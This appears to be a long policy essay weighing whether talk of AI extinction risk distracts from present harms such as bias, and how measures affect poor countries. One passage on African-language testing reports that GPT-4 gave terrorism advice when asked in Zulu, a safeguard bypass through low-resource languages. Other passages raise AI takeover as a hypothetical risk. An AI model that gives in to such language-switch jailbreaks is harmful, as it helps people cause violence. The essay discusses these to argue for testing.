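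Blake Richards and three colleagues explained in the magazine Noema that summer how distraction might work. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a few prominent voices can shift everybody's focus. They worried more about attention being drawn away from subjects outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war, than from biased software.

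*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a version of this argument about the Global South. It accepts that nobody should dismiss existential risk entirely, but objects to wealthy countries treating it as the most important risk. It argues that doing so attracts capital to the digital economy at the expense of formerly colonized peoples, and that disinformation of the kind Kenya has already suffered would do more damage in the Global South.

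Swoboda and colleagues turned the distraction argument into premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
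3. Talk of existential risk therefore distracts from those harms.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The paper discloses his affiliation.

On investment, they note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise. They think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the fear. They are probably right about 2023, but the critics have a better example in the founding of OpenAI, for which Altman gave Yudkowsky some of the credit.

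Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that talk of extinction gave AI executives their influence, which came from money and power they already had. Tobacco and energy executives used their influence to play risks down. Swoboda and colleagues grant that executives who resist regulation could distract from present harms, but say that companies in most industries do this.

Swoboda and colleagues' answer on companies' framing is weaker. They point out that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies care about immediate harm to their brands. But harm to the people who suffer most from AI may not damage a brand. A man who loses his benefits because of faulty software is unlikely to embarrass its maker as much as a ridiculous picture would. They concede that companies could cause some distraction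 if they talked abstractly about future systems and explicitly played down current harms, but they think this would be risky because frightened voters usually want more regulation.

California offers mixed evidence on whether talk of catastrophe distracts politicians from present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. A year later, he signed a different bill on catastrophic risk and vetoed one that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The second pair of decisions looks more like distraction. But Newsom justified both vetoes partly by the burden on business, which explains them better than any change in how much he feared extinction.

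Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data might do little to reduce existential risk, on some accounts of where that risk comes from. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported".

That is a fair verdict on the argument as they wrote it, but they ask critics to prove more than necessary, because any one of the four effects could cause some distraction without the other three. They also mostly offer other explanations for what critics have noticed, and seldom measure anything themselves.

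### What the public worries about

The best measurements come from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three treatment groups each read five headlines with short summaries. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they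 happened.

The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
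| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. People in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

Critics can point to Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less (−0.42 points), a result that only just missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051). Study 3 did not replicate it. Calculated from the figures Hoes and Gilardi report, Study 3's margin of error is a little under 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 would be hard to reconcile with its result. But participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in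 Study 3 rated them all, and only Study 2 included Britons.

Participants also answered after reading just five headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. Hoes words the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

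A much smaller survey, run as a project for a course on AI safety, also found no distraction. Among its 82 respondents, those who first answered questions about AI safety then expressed more support for policy against AI bias (β = .23, a modest effect). Answering questions about bias first had no significant effect on support for safety. But the survey compared three attitudes in each direction, making six tests. If the tests were independent, the usual 5 per cent threshold would give about a one in four chance of at least one significant result even if question order had no effect, so the survey adds very little to the evidence from Zurich.

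The public may never have paid enough attention to extinction for it to distract from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

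Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organizations and want governments to reduce existential risk. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, because people can connect these with their own lives. If campaigners take this advice, campaigns about extinction will bring some present harms more publicity. They may not help with the harms that matter most to the critics, such as bias, which Trippenbach and colleagues mention along with extinction as something that can seem abstract and far from daily life. Bias is not abstract to people like Robert Williams, but they are a smaller audience than worried parents.

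### Why opinions don't settle what happens to budgets

Warnings about extinction can take time away from present harms without making anyone less worried about those harms. Survey respondents can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has to divide a limited number of days between them. Suppose it has ten days for hearings on AI and divides them in proportion to its members' concern, which is 8 for bias and 4 for extinction. Bias gets about 6.7 days. If a frightening briefing then raises concern about extinction to 7, bias gets only about 5.3 days. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's would find no distraction in this case, because the members are as worried about bias as they were before.

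The same briefing could also help. If it persuaded the committee to spend 15 days on AI, bias would get 8 of them. The ratings are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

The public may also have little influence on the outcome. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters don't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. A few hundred officials, donors and lobbyists could therefore move money away from present harms without any change in public opinion. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) interpret the Zurich result similarly, as evidence about individuals that does not settle what happens to funding,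 expertise and regulators' attention.

### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on a late-2023 analysis for their evidence about attention and funding. It compared the months before and after that spring's open letters. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak.

Google searches for most of the critics and their organizations held steady or rose after the letters. The analysis also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for other subjects, allowing for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about existential risk seemed to increase interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and to reduce interest in copyright. The estimated effect on searches for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative,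 with a range that excluded zero, although those searches rose a good deal over the period. These estimates assume that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which the author admitted was unrealistic.

Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also gained Twitter followers faster once warnings of extinction were in the news. Journalists covering those warnings probably needed someone who disagreed with them. A critic's fame is useful, but it doesn't necessarily help the people she speaks about.

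Grants are better evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The author warned that foundations take months to decide on grants, so these might not yet reflect a change in priorities.

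Talk of catastrophe does not seem to have drawn money away from present harms, which foundations clearly still fund. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, pledged $500 million over five years to make AI serve people in areas such as work, education and democracy. Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of work on catastrophic risk, invited bids for $40 million of technical safety research in early 2025. These sums don't show which field has more money, because the $500 million pledge covers many subjects, the $40 million was a single round from one donor, and neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

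A critic could still say that donors would have given more to work on present harms if nobody had been talking about extinction. Suppose donors spent $10 million on AI in one year, half of it on present harms, and $40 million two years later, a quarter of it on present harms. Funding for present harms has doubled to $10 million, though its share has halved. Talk of extinction has cost the field $5 million if donors would otherwise have raised that funding to $15 million, but has brought in $5 million if they would have left it at $5 million. The totals alone don't show what donors would have done, and since ChatGPT appeared only a few months before the letters, it is very hard to separate its effect on funding from theirs.

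The 2023 analysis concludes that the argument about distraction is itself a distraction, and that people should discuss how large the risks are. That is sensible up to a point, because someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will regard money spent on preventing it as wasted even if no other budget is cut. But people who agree on the size of each risk could still disagree about who should pay for the work and whether a government is neglecting its part.

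### The British institute

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) supports the critics' case about government with evidence of a "visibility gap". Researchers had documented a wide range of harms from large AI models, while some of the most influential international initiatives dealt with abstract and mainly hypothetical ones. Britain is a good place to test this claim because its government set up an institute to study AI's dangers and later narrowed the institute's scope.

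In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, from November 2023, the UK government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was among those that objected, and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a shift from safety to national security.

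Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim does not fit the brief the government had published fifteen months earlier, though it may be true of the scientists' daily work.

The government dropped bias from the institute's work and kept catastrophic risks, as the critics predicted, but Kyle was hardly acting out of fear of extinction. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised faster growth and a smaller state, though he also said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. His reason for leaving out bias was that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as discrimination.

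Other political pressures explain the change better. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The new American administration disliked official work on bias and speech, and Britain wanted its goodwill. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's announcement closely matched that week's calls to be less risk-averse about AI. On the day of his announcement, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and said it looked forward to more deals with AI companies.

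The new remit still covered several present harms. Criminals were already using AI for fraud, and Kyle said that reports of AI-generated child abuse images had quadrupled in a year. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee had earlier called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate problems. Its list of immediate problems was similar: cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. People can therefore accept the distraction argument in full without counting discrimination among the present harms.

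In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, and gave the Fairness Innovation Challenge as an example. That competition offered up to £400,000 when the government launched it in 2023, while the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million, 250 times as much. The challenge was only part of the department's work on fairness, but the gap suggests that the government gave fairness a much lower priority than the institute's work.

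Even so, this doesn't prove that work on catastrophe took money from work on present harms. Ministers provided the £100 million because they were worried about very powerful AI and wanted Britain to lead in dealing with it. Without that worry there might have been no institute, and so no work on bias to cut. Critics have a stronger case when they say that the government treated discrimination as an optional extra. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and its stated mission is to understand "the risks posed by advanced AI".

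### The summits

The agenda of the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, supports the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, sudden advances in capability or loss of control, and only one with AI's effects on society. The organisers said that they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, and that existing international bodies and national governments could deal with these better. Swoboda and colleagues accept this reason and compare it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. The comparison works better for bias in British policing than for the problems of data workers in Kenya whose employers' clients are in California, because those problems also cross borders.

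Later hosts gave the summit different names and themes. France renamed it the AI Action Summit for February 2025, and its main themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. It was the first of the series in the Global South, and its organisers set up seven working groups, one on safe and trusted AI and the others on subjects such as inclusion, skills and access to computing power.

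These summits produced mostly declarations, which suggests that talk of catastrophe was not the main thing holding back action on present harms. About 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but it was not binding, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain objected that it contained too little on national security and too little practical detail on global governance. When catastrophe moved down the agenda, business gained at least as much attention as justice did. President Macron, for example, used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

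Comparing two summits with different hosts provides only weak evidence, and a summit's agenda can influence laws years later. Governments in the Global South also gained a meeting organised around their own priorities, which they had not had at Bletchley. But the summits provide no evidence that present harms would be addressed if the "doomers" simply stopped talking.

### The American order

Both Swoboda and colleagues and the 2023 analysis relied on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. When he signed it, the order was good evidence that fear of catastrophe had not pushed bias out of American policy. It required companies training the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and it required federal agencies to give landlords, benefits programmes and contractors guidance on avoiding discrimination by algorithm. Buolamwini called the order "quite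 comprehensive".

Alex Hanna and Bender were harsher about the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House that summer. In Scientific American, they called the commitments toothless and said they hinted at a theoretical apocalypse instead of emphasizing real dangers. The commitments were weak, but one of them was to research bias, discrimination and privacy, so they didn't ignore present harms.

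President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order can be cited as proof that a single order can serve both causes, but it lasted less than fifteen months. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Fear of extinction played no part in the repeal, which removed the reporting rules for powerful models along with the civil rights guidance.

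Work on catastrophic risks fared better afterwards than work on present harms. In June 2025 the administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The following month, its AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidelines on AI risk. As in Britain, officials could keep testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon because the politicians in charge saw this as national security, a case that is much harder to make for tests of racial bias.

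## What should be done if the poor would be hit hardest

Even if an AI catastrophe would kill poor people at higher rates than rich people, that alone isn't enough reason for a government or a donor to spend money on preventing one. Poor people also die at higher rates from measles, floods and childbirth, so the same reasoning would support work on almost any danger. Defenders of the argument have to show that effort spent on AI would do more for poor people than the same effort spent elsewhere, including on improving the weak clinics that help make pandemics so unequal.

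### Preventing the disaster or protecting the people

The hypothetical pandemic described earlier has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected deaths are 1.4 million a year among the poor and 50,000 among the rich. Governments might halve the chance of the pandemic, for example by making AI companies block dangerous requests. Donors might instead halve the death rate among the poor by paying for nurses, oxygen and vaccines.

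| Measure | Poor lives saved each year | Rich lives saved each year | Poor death rate relative to rich, if the pandemic happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the pandemic's probability | 700,000 | 25,000 | 4 times |
| Halve the poor's death rate | 700,000 | 0 | 2 times |
| Do both | 1,050,000 | 25,000 | 2 times |

Either measure alone would save 700,000 poor people, so giving extra weight to the poor is no reason to choose prevention over health care. Prevention does better only because it also saves rich people. Someone who dislikes the inequality itself would choose health care, which narrows the gap in death rates between rich and poor. Once one measure is in place, adding the other saves only another 350,000 poor people, because the first has already removed half the danger.

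Nurses and oxygen would also save people in years without a pandemic. If both measures cost the same, health care would save more lives overall once it prevented 25,000 ordinary deaths a year. That threshold is low, since malaria alone kills about 600,000 people a year.

A risk of extinction could reverse this result. Suppose there is also a 0.01 per cent chance each year that AI kills everyone, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. If the same rules halved that chance, they would prevent another 400,000 expected deaths, and health care would have to prevent 425,000 ordinary deaths to match the total. But a filter that stops a terrorist from getting help with a virus may not stop an AI system from seizing power. Defenders can add the two benefits only if they can name a measure that provides both.

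The comparison also depends on how likely the pandemic is. Someone who puts its probability at 0.1 per cent should divide every number of lives in the table by ten, but the clinics would still prevent just as many ordinary deaths. Health care therefore looks better to people who doubt the danger from AI more.

Governments rarely have to choose between these measures directly. For example, a law that makes companies pay for safety tests takes no money from a clinic, though it may take up lawmakers' time.

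The numbers don't show who is responsible for the danger. If donors strengthen clinics and nobody restrains the companies, the people at risk have to adapt to a hazard that others create for profit. Their position would be like that of people living near a factory that keeps poisoning their river while a charity gives them water filters. They would want the filters, but they could fairly ask the factory to pay for them and to stop poisoning the river.

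### Vulnerability as a cause of catastrophe

Protecting people may also make an existential catastrophe less likely. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) argues that researchers on existential risk concentrate too much on hazards, and that reducing vulnerability or exposure would lower the risk too. Vulnerability here means weaknesses in humanity's social, political, economic and legal systems, which is broader than the vulnerability of the poor.

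A "boring apocalypse", in their sense, is a collapse that comes from many ordinary weaknesses and a shock that a sturdier society would have survived. They sort the weaknesses by cause:

- Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air.
- Others come from failing to act. Governments have invested too little, for example, in food sources that would survive a volcanic winter.
- Careless action causes others, such as the world's reliance on a few staple crops.
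- People keep some on purpose. An intelligence service may keep quiet about a flaw in widely used software so that it can attack a rival later, which leaves every hospital that runs the software open to the same attack.

Liu and colleagues grant that reducing vulnerability would do little against the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable. A sudden AI takeover might be another such hazard, since no hospital could protect its patients from an AI that could kill everyone. But if a takeover depended on earlier wars, unemployment and public distrust, a less vulnerable society might prevent it.

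Their evidence comes mainly from histories of collapsed civilizations, and humanity survived every collapse. They reply that once-separate civilizations have merged into one, so a collapse could spread everywhere. That is a good reason to study society's weaknesses, but it doesn't show that reducing them would prevent extinction.

They also warn that a simple technical fix, such as a subsidy for AI safety research, could give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms. Conversely, a company could praise "resilience" as an excuse to go on building something dangerous. Still, the general approach has spread. The blog post *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report in which the United Nations' disaster-risk office applied the concepts of vulnerability and exposure to global and existential catastrophes.

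Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk connects these weaknesses to inequality. It calls global injustice a driver of risk because injustice takes power away from the people nearest to a danger, such as those whose poverty exposes them to disease. Its other reasons are that elites design precautions to protect themselves and that unequal societies recover more slowly. The centre also lists the European colonization of the Americas among the catastrophes that researchers should learn from, and says that its own privilege rests partly on that history. It therefore accepts a good deal of the decolonial critique.

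The Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows how neglect of poor people can endanger others. The disease spread in Guinea for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014. If a future virus began somewhere similar, a well-equipped local clinic might detect it early enough to protect people in Paris too. The zero in the table is therefore probably too low, and spending on health care in poor countries also gives rich people some protection.

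No one knows how much injustice adds to the risk. The centre describes a research programme but gives no estimate. It also accepts that reducing poverty and reducing global risk can conflict, for example when a poor country needs fossil fuels for basic energy.

### Present harms that lead to later ones

Some present harms could make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes ways this could happen without AI more capable than the systems of its time. An *existential risk factor* is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself.

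Disinformation is one of their examples. Software that recommends whatever keeps people watching can spread false claims about vaccines, and a public that believes them will cope worse with the next pandemic. Surveillance is another, because it could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. They also think competition over AI could push states towards war and lead developers to neglect safety.

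In their diagram of these connections, tension between states affects five of six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one. They call such comparisons speculative. The diagram is more useful as a list of present harms that people worried about catastrophe also have reason to reduce.

The diagram leaves out biased decisions, the harm that critics mention most often, and shows no path from Robert Williams's wrongful arrest to a global disaster. One could add a connection through trust, since Liu and colleagues list distrust of the authorities among the weaknesses that undermine a response to disaster. Dutch tax officials, relying partly on software, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, during the pandemic. Some of those parents may well have become less willing to follow official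 health advice, but that is a guess.

Critics would not want their case to depend on a guess about whether present harms make extinction more likely. Williams's arrest was wrong whether or not it raised that risk. If donors supported work on present harms only because some of them lead to catastrophe, people whose injuries do not contribute to one would always come last. The link between present harms and catastrophe is a poor reason to fund work against discrimination, but it is a good reason for the two camps to work together on disinformation and surveillance.

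### Measures that serve both aims

In *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction, describes "considerable overlap" between what safety researchers want from regulators and what fairness and accountability researchers want. How much a measure helps either group depends largely on its details.

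Independent testing in neglected languages is probably the best example of a measure that helps both the poor and everyone else. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, report that language models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and that users can get round their safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. A tester who speaks Zulu could find that gap, which would help protect everyone, because a terrorist anywhere could use a translation program to ask in Zulu. The same tester could also notice when a model gives wrong medical advice, which would help protect patients who ask in Zulu.

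Rules on reporting incidents can also cover both kinds of harm. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Muehlhauser proposes a system something like the one in aviation, where regulators learn of accidents and near misses. He would let regulators keep many reports confidential. This might encourage companies to be frank, but the people harmed might never find out what happened to them.

The European Union has had a rule of this kind since August 2025, when its AI Act began requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination, so the reports can reveal both cyberattacks and biased hiring tools. However, the Act is meant to protect people in Europe, and Kenyans, for example, can't vote for the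 politicians who oversee it.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent both large and small injuries. It protects the very poor less well. If a court bases compensation on lost earnings, a company would owe $1.5 million for the death of a worker who would have earned $50,000 a year for 30 years, but only $30,000 for one who would have earned $1,000 a year, and it may pay nothing if her family can't afford a lawyer. Liability also deters companies less as a disaster gets bigger, because no company can pay more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Governments could partly fix these problems by setting a minimum payment for each death and requiring developers to buy insurance.

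### Measures that set the aims against each other

Other precautions against catastrophe would give more power to the companies and governments that critics already distrust. A $10 million safety test would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but it could force a start-up in Lagos to close. Lawmakers can exempt smaller models, as the European Union does by applying its incident rule only to the most powerful ones. But *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide to the choices lawmakers face, points out that spreading AI among more developers may make rules harder to enforce. Muehlhauser's list includes a narrow exemption from competition law so that the leading developers can cooperate on safety. He wants to preserve the law's basic aims, but regulators would have to watch closely for companies that used their safety meetings to keep out rivals.

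American chip controls show how a precaution can exclude poorer countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to keep powerful AI away from rivals and from people who might use it to make weapons. The rule sorted countries into three groups by their access to advanced AI chips. It left 18 close allies, none of them in Africa or Latin America, largely free to buy the chips. It barred China, Russia and some others, and set limits for most of the rest, including India, Brazil and Kenya. In May, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

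The rule would have done less damage in Africa than its map suggested, because orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's limit and few African buyers wanted more. It would have affected larger customers in India or Brazil sooner. Even so, the US government decided which countries it trusted, and a Kenyan laboratory could have lost access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

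A worldwide limit on the computing power used to train a model would be fairer. Today it would restrict a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, and leave a university in Nairobi free to train its much smaller models. It could still harm poor people if the largest models would have led to new medicines. Governments would also need a way to check that nobody was cheating, and the countries with the most inspectors would probably dominate that work.

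Surveillance is the hardest case, because it could reduce one existential risk while increasing another. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of an argument by Nick Bostrom, says it is a weakness that states can't watch people closely enough to stop a small group from doing something almost everyone opposes. Liu and colleagues accept that AI surveillance could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but warn that it could also help a totalitarian government choose its targets. If such a government lasted forever, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

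Surveillance would also produce many more cases like Williams's. Suppose software could identify everyone planning a biological attack and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000. In a country of 50 million people with ten plotters, it would flag all ten and about 50,000 innocent people. Those without money or lawyers would find it hardest to clear their names. Checking orders for dangerous genetic material would be much less intrusive, because inspectors would watch a few suppliers instead of the whole population.

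Conflicts can arise even when the proposal comes from the Global South. In their 2023 paper on the influence of apparent bystanders, Abungu and colleagues discuss a training method in which people rate a model's answers so that developers can steer it towards helpful and harmless ones. Workers in countries such as Kenya do much of the labelling. Abungu and colleagues suggest that those countries raise the workers' minimum wage and require employers to provide psychological support. This would help workers like Mophat Okinyi, and it might also slow the development of dangerous AI by making the labelling more expensive.

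Paying human raters more and supporting them better might not slow AI development much. Proponents admit that the biggest companies could probably afford the extra cost, and that developers are already experimenting with AI raters in place of people. A company might also save money by using fewer ratings, which could make its models less safe. But higher wages and better support would be worth having even if they did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

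They also suggest taxing the labelling industry. They recognise that a poor country would be reluctant to drive business away, and propose using aid and loan conditions to persuade it. Donors would then be using the country's poverty to make it give up jobs for the whole world's safety. If the rest of the world wants that protection, it could compensate the workers the tax would harm.

### Who decides

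Critics can agree that a measure would save poor people's lives and still object that the argument for it presents the poor only as people to be saved, while others decide which dangers to save them from. Orembo makes a version of this objection in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

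Orembo distinguishes *model risks*, which come from what an AI system can do, from *deployment risks*, which depend on where and how people use it. She calls fears of deception, biological attacks and loss of human control "legitimate concerns", but she thinks more ordinary systems already threaten livelihoods in countries with weak institutions. Her examples include credit scores that exclude informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model can pass every test in a rich country's laboratory and still cause harm elsewhere, because the tests don't cover the local courts, clinics and languages.

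Orembo reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that the risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, partly because of its structural vulnerabilities. The panel's examples included machine translations of "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Orembo shares this premise with defenders of the unequal-burden argument but draws a different conclusion. She wants African institutions that can test imported systems and produce their own evidence about safety. Since few of the continent's 54 countries could afford this alone, she suggests a regional institute under the African Union.

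In July 2026, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Orembo, the safety session was about making national rules compatible, as if countries already agreed on what safety meant. A delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrating AI infrastructure in a few places also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks. If only a few countries can test models, other countries have to base their arguments on what those few choose to measure.

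Other researchers who work on Africa want African countries to have a bigger say because they fear a catastrophe. Wiaterek and colleagues warn that advanced AI could cause devastation or even human extinction before its promised benefits arrive. They expect the effects to be disproportionately severe in Africa, and want African countries to take part in international work with "agency", not just as "an affected stakeholder". They think national bodies, which could take two years or more to build, would be too slow. They therefore ask the Africa AI Council, which an alliance of 40 African countries set up, to appoint a group of experts at once and then a permanent task force. They also object that Africa is excluded from the discussions of the international network of AI safety institutes, though Orembo notes that Kenya takes part.

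These proposals are more like Orembo's than the dispute between critics and defenders suggests, since all of them would have African experts test AI in African conditions. They differ mainly on what to test first, which an African institute could decide for itself.

Abungu and colleagues think Global South governments could also influence international rules, and give two precedents. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India led poorer countries in insisting that rich countries make deeper cuts in emissions, and the agreement reflected this. In 2001, after African countries and their allies campaigned for access to AIDS medicines, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented drugs. Two years later, the members let countries without drug factories import the copies.

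The comparison with medicines is encouraging but imperfect. India and Brazil could make the drugs themselves, so a change in the rules had an immediate effect. Few countries in the Global South could build a rival to the best AI models, and the companies that make those models don't need their permission. Abungu and colleagues answer that some of these countries could host important data centres, and that India, for one, has developers who could adapt openly released models into dangerous ones, which gives India more influence than Malawi.

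They want Global South countries in the talks from the start, partly because governments that had to fight their way in would distrust the result. They also want someone to make sure that officials don't uncritically accept the idea that highly capable AI is essential for development, and they suggest training conferences. Officials should hear about the dangers, but if the organisers have already settled on the right answer, they are persuading officials rather than consulting them. It would be fairer to ask beforehand what would happen if the officials heard all the evidence and still wanted faster progress.

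Giving governments a say doesn't necessarily give poor people one. A minister may want AI to monitor the opposition, and a delegate in Geneva may never have met the farmers she speaks for. Orembo would therefore involve civil society groups, which often hear about harm well before it reaches official records. These groups can be unrepresentative too, but people can complain to them without going through the state that harmed them.

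People may also reasonably value some things more than safety. Liu and colleagues describe how residents returned to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, although some experts thought it wiser to abandon the city. They say that people often have legitimate reasons of culture, history and identity for living with danger. A poor community might likewise accept some extra risk from AI in return for medical advice it could not otherwise get. An outsider who overruled that choice might save lives, but could hardly claim to act on the community's own priorities.

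A community can accept a risk only for itself, so no village, company or government may accept a risk of extinction for everyone else. For dangers that cross borders, poor countries need a say in a joint decision, and an equal vote in the United Nations won't give them much say if AI companies can ignore the result. Donors could start by funding African institutes to test AI and letting them choose the tests. Some would probably begin with biological weapons and others with medical translation.
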